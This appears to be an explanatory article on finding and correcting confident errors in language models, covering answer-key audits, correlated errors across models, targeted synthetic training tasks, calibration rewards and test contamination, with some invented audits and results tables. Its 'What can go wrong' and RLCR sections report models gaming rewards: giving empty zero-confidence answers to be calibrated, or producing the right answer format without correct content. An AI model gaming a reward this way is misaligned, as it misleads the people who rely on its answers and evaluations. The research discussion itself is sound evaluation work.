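Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, studied documents that give familiar words a special meaning. In one contract, "Trademarks" means only the names on an attached list, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list, GPT-5.6-terra answered incorrectly when it saw only the reporting clause and correctly when it also saw the definition.

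Most of Wu and Xiao's detailed results come from 761 multiple-choice questions with invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 questions wrong. On the subset used to compare types of word, it was wrong on 44% of questions about redefined common words, but only 25% of those about made-up words. This may be because an unfamiliar word is a sign that a definition is missing.

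Three warning signals each separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of about 0.62: disagreement among ten repeated answers, the entropy of those answers, and stated confidence. For redefined common words, the AUROC fell to 0.56 for the first two signals and to 0.46 for stated confidence, slightly below the 0.5 expected by chance.

A language model drafted the answer keys. Two other models checked 20 of the synthetic questions, and both agreed with the key on 18. The keys are probably mostly sound, since DeepSeek matched 97% of them once it had the definitions. None of the questions were about science, but the same problem can arise in a laboratory. For example, the chemist's group might use "noncompetitive" for any inhibitor that lowers Vmax, including those that also change Km. A model that sees only one page of results will use the textbook meaning, because nothing on the page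 shows that the group's definition is different.

Another way to find such errors is to add the definition and see whether the answer changes. Definitions from the source document corrected 209 of DeepSeek's answers and made 6 correct ones wrong. Definitions that DeepSeek wrote without seeing the source corrected 86 answers and made 79 correct ones wrong, so the definition has to come from the document.

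Wu and Xiao also tried to automatically find questions that a large model would get wrong. They gave the answer key to Qwen2.5-7B, a small, cheap model, and ranked the questions using the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. The ranking predicted DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.85. Evaluators with 10,000 questions could use this kind of ranking to pick a few hundred for the expensive model and the experts. They would still have to check the answer keys, because a question with a wrong key probably ranks high too. The ranking also predicted errors on words with their usual meaning, so it picks out hard questions in general.

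### Why repetition can mislead

DeepSeek gave the same wrong answer in all ten repeats on 93 of the 229 questions it first got wrong. Taking a majority vote over the ten answers left 142 of the errors, or 62%. Voting removes errors that vary between attempts, but not errors caused by a missing definition, because the definition is missing in every attempt.

False information can have the same effect. In an experiment described in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the background passages for general-knowledge questions to include plausible errors. Three small models that read these passages often gave consistent but wrong answers. An evaluator who took consistency as a sign of knowledge would have trusted those answers.

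*Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) tested whether confident errors are more easily disturbed than confident correct answers, which would make the errors easier to find. GPT-4.1-mini answered 532 yes/no questions and was wrong with at least 80% confidence on 21.1% of them. Okutomi gave three open models 40 of the questions it had confidently answered wrong and 40 it had confidently answered correctly, added a little noise to the numbers that represent each question, and measured how far each model's internal state moved. The two groups of questions showed no clear difference in any of the models.

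This is weak evidence that confident errors are stable, because the open models may not have made the same errors as GPT-4.1-mini and the study didn't sort the questions by their answers. Okutomi also tested whether signals that need no answer key could predict which of 11 subject areas would benefit from a prompt to self-check. Neither the uncertainty in GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence nor the change in its confidence between prompts predicted this. The error rate, which requires a key, predicted it well, with a rank correlation of 0.85, partly because areas with more errors have more to gain.

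### Do different models make different mistakes?

Asking models from several companies helps find confident errors only if the models make different errors. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,125 questions from 43 research scenarios, such as planning a synthesis or working out a molecule's structure from its spectrum. Scores varied widely between scenarios. GPT-5 scored 85% on planning syntheses and 23% on finding structures from spectra. In chemistry and physics, GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to do well or poorly on the same scenarios, with correlations between their scores all above 0.8.

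These are correlations in accuracy, although The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research* describes them as correlated error profiles. Two models could both score 85% on syntheses and 23% on structures and still fail on different syntheses. Finding out whether they share errors requires comparing their answers question by question.

Song and colleagues did this for some scenarios. On 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous material, all four models made the same mistake on four questions. The results that The Decoder reproduces imply an average accuracy of 78%. If the models' errors were independent, all four would fail on the same question about 0.2% of the time, so even one such question among the 22 would be surprising. The results on the properties of metal complexes are weaker evidence of shared errors. All four models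 failed on 40% of these questions, but their average accuracy was only 25%, so independent errors would produce about 32%.

Some overlap in the models' errors is normal because some questions are harder than others. Song and colleagues think similar training data is a plausible cause of the rest. A wrong answer key would produce the same overlap, since four good models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong. When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, that is a good reason to have an expert check the question, but it doesn't show which answer is right.

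These models date from 2025, but newer ones share errors too. In Wu and Xiao's study, DeepSeek V4 Flash also missed 78% of the synthetic questions that GPT-6 Astra missed. If their errors were independent, the expected figure would be 29%. A second model is most useful when it confidently disagrees with the first, because then at least one of them has made a confident error. Experts should still check some of the answers that all the models agree on.

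### An audit of 1,000 confident answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with more than 90% confidence, and an automatic grader marks 80 of them wrong. Suppose also that about 2% of the answer keys are faulty, which is about 20 questions. If the model answers all 20 correctly, the grader will mark those answers wrong, and the faulty keys would account for about a quarter of the apparent errors.

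To separate the two, experts in the right field solve the 80 questions without seeing the key or the model's answer. The evaluator mixes in 100 questions on which the model and the key agree, so that the experts can't assume that every question is disputed. In this invented audit, they find the following for the 80 answers:

| Finding | Answers |
|---|---|
| The key is wrong, or the question has no single answer | 20 |
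| The key is right, but the grader rejected an equivalent answer | 5 |
| The model is wrong | 55 |

The confirmed error rate is 5.5%, not 8%. Some errors may remain among the 920 answers that the grader accepted, for instance where the model and the answer key are wrong in the same way. If the experts find no errors in the 100 of these they checked, the error rate among all 920 is probably below 3%, which still allows up to 27 errors. At two hours per question, the audit takes 360 hours, or about six and a half hours for each confirmed error.

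An audit may find that the model is at fault for only a small share of its apparent errors. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol on six benchmarks. The physicists blamed the question or answer key for 194, the grader for 95 and the model for 19. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18.

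The model's share of 6% may not hold elsewhere. Ansari and colleagues chose 250 of the cases because the model got them wrong on every attempt, and faulty answer keys are especially common among such questions. The physicists could also see the model's response, which may have persuaded them in doubtful cases. Nobody recorded the model's confidence, so it isn't clear how many of the 19 were confident errors.

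### Sorting the errors by cause

Once the experts have confirmed the errors, they can look for what the errors have in common. Ansari and colleagues examined 45 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol still got wrong in at least three of four attempts after the corrections, and describe three recurring causes:

| Cause | In physics | How it might look for the enzyme |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a related question | The model found the factors 48, 16 and 128, then added their reciprocals when the question asked for their sum | It gives the rate at 60 µM without the inhibitor, which is 75, when asked for the rate with it |
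| Overlooking an allowed case | It accepted that a material is superconducting, although the question allowed for electrons that can't move between sites | It never considers an uncompetitive inhibitor |
| Using a valid result where it doesn't apply | It used a centre-of-mass argument for fragments that may land at different times | It uses the Michaelis–Menten equation where excess substrate slows the enzyme |

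Shi and colleagues sort data analysis errors by the stage at which they occur: scope, variable, function, relationship or conclusion. Larger models make fewer errors in the first two stages, but errors in the other three persist. Experts reviewing a strong model should therefore check the later stages especially carefully, including the choice of equation. Recording the first step that went wrong also helps, since one early mistake can cause several later ones.

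Suppose 30 of the 55 errors in the invented audit come from questions about two-day experiments, where the model seems to have used the wrong day's controls. The evaluator can test this explanation by rewriting the 30 questions so that all the measurements come from one day. If the model then gets most of them right, using the wrong controls probably caused the errors. If it still fails, the experts have to look for another cause.

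### How common are the errors in use?

The 30 errors show that the weakness exists, but they don't give a fair estimate of how often it occurs, because the evaluator picked this slice after seeing many errors in it, some of which may have been bad luck. To estimate the rate, the evaluator needs new questions about two-day experiments. If the model gives 150 confident answers to them and 30 are wrong, the estimated error rate in this slice is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 26%.

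For the rate across all of a laboratory's questions, the evaluator needs a random sample of the questions its chemists actually ask. Suppose experts check 300 answers above 90% confidence and find no errors. If the true error rate were r, the chance of this would be

(1 − r)³⁰⁰

If experts check 300 answers and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none. In general, n answers without an error put the 95% upper limit at about 3/n, so lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 error-free answers. This calculation assumes that the experts miss nothing and that the questions are independent. If the 300 questions were all versions of a single enzyme question, the result would apply to little beyond that question.

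The yield of a search can't replace this sample. The 27% in *Beat the Machine* is the share of errors among pages that people had chosen because they expected the program to fail, so it doesn't show how often the program fails on ordinary pages. How much a weakness matters also depends on who uses the model. Suppose the model's confident answers are wrong 20% of the time on two-day experiments and 1% of the time on everything else. In a laboratory where 2% of the questions involve two-day experiments, the overall rate is

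0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 1% ≈ 1.4%

In a laboratory where 60% do, it is 12.4%.

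## How are confident errors turned into training data, and does it help?

Suppose experts have confirmed a group of similar errors. In one, an enzyme works at a rate of 50 at 20 µM substrate, an inhibitor lowers the rate to 25, and the model concludes with 95% confidence that the inhibitor is noncompetitive. A competitive inhibitor could have lowered the rate just as much, so the correct reply is that a drop in rate at one substrate concentration doesn't show which type of inhibitor it is.

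The developer could add this question and its correct answer to the training data. The model would probably learn that answer, but it might make the same mistake with a different enzyme. To change the habit, the developer needs many varied tasks where the habit leads to errors, and a reliable way to check the answers.

### Building the tasks

The developer first states the faulty inference in one sentence: the model treats a drop in rate at one low substrate concentration as evidence of noncompetitive inhibition, although competitive inhibition also predicts the drop. If this diagnosis is right, the model should make the same mistake with other enzymes and other concentrations, and the developer can check that before building anything.

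The next step is to write a program that generates tasks. The six examples below differ only in the additional information. In all of them, the rates without inhibitor are 50 at 20 µM and 95 at 380 µM, and the rate with inhibitor at 20 µM is 25.

| Additional information | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| The rate with inhibitor at 380 µM is 86.4 | Competitive |
| The inhibitor concentration is twice Ki | Competitive |
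| The rate with inhibitor at 380 µM is 47.5 | Noncompetitive |
| The inhibitor concentration equals Ki | Noncompetitive |
| A repeat with inhibitor at 20 µM also gives 25 | Can't be decided |
| None | Can't be decided |

The model's habit gives the right answer on the two noncompetitive items. The set needs them because a model trained only on its mistakes could learn never to answer "noncompetitive". With this mix, a model that always gives the same answer is right a third of the time. Counting the measurements doesn't help a model guess the answer either, since one inhibited rate is enough when the question gives Ki.

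The program then varies the constants, the noise, the units and the wording. Noise makes some items ambiguous, so the program fits both equations to each item and keeps only those where the evidence is either clearly sufficient or clearly insufficient to choose between them. A second program, written independently, should reach the same answers, and a chemist should solve a sample without seeing the answer key.

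An audit in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) found that some generated tasks had wrong answers or left out necessary evidence, and others had drifted away from the weakness they were supposed to address. Running the original model on the new tasks helps to catch drift, because it should fail the tasks where its habit leads to a wrong answer and pass those where the habit leads to the right one.

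The enzyme is an easy case because a simulator supplies the answers. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that in materials research, a calculation can take hours and only roughly indicate whether a material is stable, while making the material can take months. They recommend using scientific simulations to check answers during training. The risk is that the model also learns the simulator's simplifications, such as the assumption that excess substrate never slows an enzyme.

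When no program can check an answer, a rubric can penalize the faulty inference directly. In *Autodata* (2026), an AI agent writes research questions from computer science papers. Each question has 10 to 15 grading criteria, three to five of which deduct points for specific reasoning errors. A rubric for the enzyme could deduct points for naming a mechanism from data at a single concentration, but a model would have to grade the answers, and its mistakes would affect the training.

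### Worked solutions or rewards?

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to reproduce worked solutions, and it matters who wrote them. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the original solutions to a set of school mathematics problems. Its accuracy on that kind of problem fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they trained it on its own correct solutions instead, accuracy rose to 94.6%. They think the original solutions disrupted the model's usual way of reasoning.

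In the enzyme example, the developer could have the model attempt each task many times and keep the solutions that reach the right answer by valid steps. If the habit is so strong that the model never succeeds, the developer can add a hint, then remove the hint from the training example.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't need worked solutions. The model makes several attempts at a task, a program gives each attempt 1 or 0, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A common version, GRPO, compares the attempts with one another:

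advantage of an attempt = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight attempts fail, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This is a particular problem for confident errors, because the model tends to repeat them. A model with a 1% chance of answering correctly gets at least one of eight attempts right only about 8% of the time.

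*SwS* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by keeping only the new problems that the model solves in roughly 25–75% of attempts. The enzyme developer could likewise start with easier items, such as ones where the model works out the rate predicted under each mechanism before deciding which mechanism is right.

Their filter also tends to remove answer keys that are wrong at random, because it keeps items where the model sometimes matches the key, and a model rarely matches a random mistake. A benchmark filter that discards the items models can solve has the opposite effect and leaves a higher share of wrong keys. But their filter won't remove mistakes that the model shares. Liang and colleagues had another model label the problems and kept those on which at least half of its answers agreed. If that model had the same habit about inhibitors, it would label undecidable items "noncompetitive",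 the trained model would often agree, and the filter would keep the wrong keys.

### Scoring the confidence as well

A reward of 1 or 0 doesn't depend on how confident the model was. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from it and call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With p as the stated confidence and y as 1 or 0, as before,

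reward = y − (p − y)²

A wrong answer at 95% confidence earns −0.90, a wrong answer at 50% earns −0.25, and a correct one at 95% earns almost 1. If the answer's true chance of being correct is q, the expected reward works out to

q² − (p − q)²

As with the Brier score alone, the expected reward is highest when p = q. It then equals q², so the reward also favors giving the answer most likely to be right.

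Training a model to be calibrated still requires a reward for correctness. When Damani and colleagues rewarded a model only for calibration, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but never correct. Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic one caused a similar collapse in a small guessing task, where the model always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence. On ordinary questions the model didn't collapse, but its accuracy was about three points lower than with the Brier score.

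The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining information from several documents. For two thirds of the questions, the researchers had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs. The table compares the ordinary 1-or-0 reward with RLCR, with calibration error in percentage points:

| Test | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 37 → 3 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
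| Average of six other benchmarks | 53.9% → 56.2% | 46 → 21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| GPQA (one of the six) | 39.5% → 41.5% | 60 → 16 | 0.50 → 0.55 |
| CommonsenseQA (one of the six) | 90.8% → 91.3% | 9 → 30 | 0.50 → 0.73 |

On HotpotQA, the model became almost perfectly calibrated with little or no loss of accuracy. The results were less encouraging on GPQA, the only benchmark here made up of expert science questions. The model stopped claiming near-certainty, but its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.55 ± 0.05). For a chemist deciding which answers to check, it would be about as useful as a model that stated 40% confidence on every question.

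A developer can also leave the model unchanged and train a second model to estimate whether the first one's answers are right. This did almost as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with a calibration error of 7 points, and equally well on GPQA, with an error of 16 points. It did worse on average across the other benchmarks, and it requires running two models.

RLCR may help newer models less on the kind of question they were trained on. With Qwen3-8B, it reduced the HotpotQA error only from 36 to 23 points. The study tested only small models, so it doesn't show what RLCR would do for a leading model of late 2026.

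### Does reinforcement learning make models overconfident?

Xie and colleagues argue that it does, and that supervised training improves calibration. They compared GRPO, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. All three used the same training data from seven reading, commonsense and mathematics tasks. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen option, or to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct.

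| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 16.3 | 0.806 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 13.5 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 11.7 | 0.785 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 3.4 | 0.879 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly did best, but GRPO and DPO reduced the calibration error slightly, and only DPO made the AUROC worse. The paper attributes the lower errors to the rise in accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if the model remains just as confident. The model had already been trained with GRPO before the experiment, so the table shows that supervised training can reduce a model's overconfidence, but not that reinforcement learning caused it.

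There is still a good argument that a 1-or-0 reward pushes models towards certainty. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, and the model says "Yes, it's correct" with probability r. Its expected reward is

0.6r + 0.4(1 − r)

This is highest when r = 1, so training pushes the model to say "Yes" every time. Supervised training on the same cases works best when r = 0.6, the share of examples labelled "Yes". The CommonsenseQA results fit this. In the second-lowest tenth of answers by confidence, the GRPO model was almost 100% confident and 54% correct, while the fine-tuned model was 61% confident and 61% correct.

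Damani and colleagues also found mixed results. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced calibration error on HotpotQA, the training task, from 53 to 37 points because accuracy rose sharply, but raised it from 40 to 46 points on the other benchmarks. A developer who checks calibration only on the training task could therefore miss the increase on other tasks.

Neither study compared supervised training with RLCR on the same model and data, so the choice between them is still open. Xie and colleagues tested only the kinds of task they had trained on, so their 3.4 points should be compared with RLCR's 3 points on HotpotQA, not with its 21 points elsewhere.

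### Is targeted data better than more data?

A model usually improves with more training, so a test of targeted data needs a comparison with the same amount of untargeted data. Zeng and colleagues made this comparison in their EvalTree study. They had a language model write two equal-sized sets of new training questions, one guided by the weaknesses EvalTree had found and the other by a general description of the whole benchmark. They repeated the training with five random seeds.

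On the mathematics benchmark MATH, guidance from EvalTree raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as the general description did. It also did best on DS-1000, a set of data science programming problems. Zeng and colleagues found the weaknesses in one part of each benchmark and measured the gains on another part. The language model saw five real benchmark questions each time it wrote a new one. Both approaches used these examples, so the comparison is fair, but the gains may not extend to other styles of question.

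Liang and colleagues report larger gains, but with a weaker comparison. During a first round of training, they recorded the problems on which the model's accuracy never reached 50% and was falling. Another model recombined the mathematical concepts in these problems into new problems, with more on the topics where the first model was weaker. After models were trained on 40,000 of the new problems together with the old data, average scores on eight mathematics benchmarks were 10.0 points higher for a 7-billion-parameter model and 7.7 points higher for a 32-billion-parameter one.

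These gains are relative to a model that trained for the same number of steps on the old problems alone, so any 40,000 fresh problems might have helped. The averages also depend on single runs of two competition exams with 30 problems each. On one exam, the larger comparison model scored 6.7% in that run but averaged 24.6% over 32 runs. With the paper's 32-run results for both exams, the gains shrink to 8.3 and 4.3 points.

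The same paper includes a fairer test, though with existing problems instead of new ones. The researchers added either 40,000 problems similar to the model's failures or 40,000 random problems from the same collection. The targeted set did better, but the paper shows this only in a graph. The random problems also soon became easy for the model, so the targeted set may have helped because it was harder rather than because of its topics. Comparing it with a random set of equal difficulty would separate the two explanations.

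Results from 2026 are mixed. In *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, a version of the method that generated tasks from randomly chosen examples scored 62.4, apparently 1.8 points below the full method. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* reports that targeted synthetic images dramatically improved image models. However, the comparison models received no synthetic images, so the improvement could come from the extra data.

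*Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (2026) compared targeted with random synthetic images for training a model that finds camouflaged objects. With three training runs per group, the targeted images seemed to raise the main accuracy measure by 0.0050. With eight, the gain was 0.0024, about a third of the ordinary variation between runs. The experiment could have detected a larger effect, so this is reasonable evidence that targeting did little there. But the researchers chose images where the model was uncertain, which would miss confident errors. We can therefore infer little from this result about training on errors that experts have confirmed.

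None of these experiments tested reasoning about laboratory science. Bisht and colleagues cite a related success from 2016, when a program trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose conditions for making new compounds better than experienced chemists did. But that program learned from failed experiments rather than from a model's own wrong answers. The idea that training on the enzyme tasks would improve a model's scientific reasoning is therefore a guess based mostly on results in mathematics.

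### What can go wrong?

**The model may learn the form of a good answer without the correct content.** Sahoo trained a model to respond to questions beyond its knowledge by naming the missing concepts and suggesting a search query. Part of the reward was for using the correct format and listing at least three concepts, whether or not they were correct. The model produced the correct format 99.5% of the time, but the overlap between its answers and the reference concepts rose only from 0.0421 to 0.0436 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model trained on the enzyme tasks could learn to write "the data don't decide this, and I would measure at a higher concentration" whatever the table of rates shows.

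**Training may make the model worse at other things.** In one version of RLCR for mathematics, Damani and colleagues first trained the model on 500 example solutions with written analyses of what might be wrong. Accuracy on non-mathematical benchmarks was 43.8% with this step and 50.9% without it. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the model often worked out the right answer but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the instructions telling it not to do that raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the apparent loss of ability came from a formatting habit that the researchers wouldn't have discovered from the scores alone.

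**The model may hedge too much.** RLCR raised the calibration error on CommonsenseQA from 9 to 30 points while the model was right 91% of the time. Overconfidence can't explain an average gap of 30 points at that accuracy, so the model must have been underconfident. Suppose a model in the chemist's laboratory is right 99% of the time but states 60% confidence. The laboratory would spend two days checking each answer, when skipping the check would waste only 0.2 days on average. Training with too many undecidable items could also make a model underconfident.

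**Fine-tuning on new facts may increase false answers.** In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues reported in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that models were slow to learn new facts through fine-tuning. As the models learned them, they gave more wrong answers to questions about facts they had known before. One explanation is that training a model to state things it has no basis for teaches it to do so in general. Xie and colleagues' later result with the model's own solutions is compatible with this, though they studied reasoning style rather than new facts.

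The enzyme tasks don't require new facts, since the model has presumably learned both equations and fails to apply them. If an error comes from a missing fact, such as how many tendons a hummingbird's tail bone supports, letting the model look it up may be safer than training the model on it.

### Keeping the test separate

Once a developer has used a model's failure on a test item to design training data, that item can no longer measure improvement fairly. Randomly dividing the generated enzyme tasks into a training set and a test set doesn't solve this, because both sets contain the same templates. In the MuSR experiment on contamination, training on reworded copies of half the items raised scores on the other half as much as on the copied half.

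The developer therefore has to divide the tasks by **family**, meaning all tasks from the same template, source experiment or scenario. Each family goes entirely into training or entirely into the test. Someone who hasn't seen the training generator should write the test families, and the developer should finalize them before training starts.

Questions from a different subfield are a harder test of whether the model has learned the inference. In pharmacology, a drug called an agonist activates a receptor, and an antagonist weakens its effect. A high enough dose of agonist overcomes a competitive antagonist, but a noncompetitive one still lowers the maximum effect. A single weak response at a low dose isn't enough to determine which kind of antagonist is present. The logic is the same as for the enzyme, but the question doesn't contain the phrases about substrates and Vmax that a model might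 have memorized.

The table below shows invented results for three copies of a model, each trained on 10,000 tasks. The first copy trains on chemistry problems of similar difficulty but unrelated to inhibitors, the second on a single enzyme template whose answer is always "competitive", and the third on the balanced mix from the start of this section, in varied wording. Each row is based on 200 questions, except the last, which is based on 2,000.

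| Correct answers | Before training | Untargeted | One template | Balanced mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive, same template, new numbers | 10% | 15% | 97% | 94% |
| Competitive, new wording | 11% | 16% | 48% | 91% |
| Noncompetitive, same template | 96% | 95% | 22% | 93% |
| Data can't decide | 5% | 8% | 4% | 88% |
| Receptors, all three answers mixed | 37% | 39% | 35% | 74% |
| Unrelated science questions | 78% | 79% | 74% | 78% |

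On the first row alone, training on one template looks slightly better than training on the balanced mix. This is because the model has replaced one habit with another, and the third row shows that it now usually answers "competitive" when the inhibitor is noncompetitive. It also scores four points lower on unrelated science. That difference would be well within the margin of error on 200 questions, but it is probably a real loss on 2,000.

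The model trained on the balanced mix learned something closer to a general skill. Its score on receptors rose from 37% to 74%, while the untargeted model scored 39%, so extra chemistry practice doesn't explain the gain. The model is still worse at receptors than at enzymes, so it has learned part of the general inference and part of how the enzyme questions work. The developer should repeat each kind of training several times, because a single run may be unusually good or bad.

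The developer also has to count confident errors on every row. A model could give the same wrong answers but state 60% confidence instead of 95%, and its confident errors would disappear without any improvement in its chemistry. That would still help a laboratory that uses stated confidence to decide what to check, as long as confidence in the *correct* answers hadn't fallen equally far.

If the developer sees the receptor score and writes new training tasks about receptors, the receptor family becomes training data too, and the next round needs another sealed family. Developers who plan several rounds should set aside several test families at the start and open one per round. Otherwise they will choose the training recipe that happens to do best on a test they have already used.
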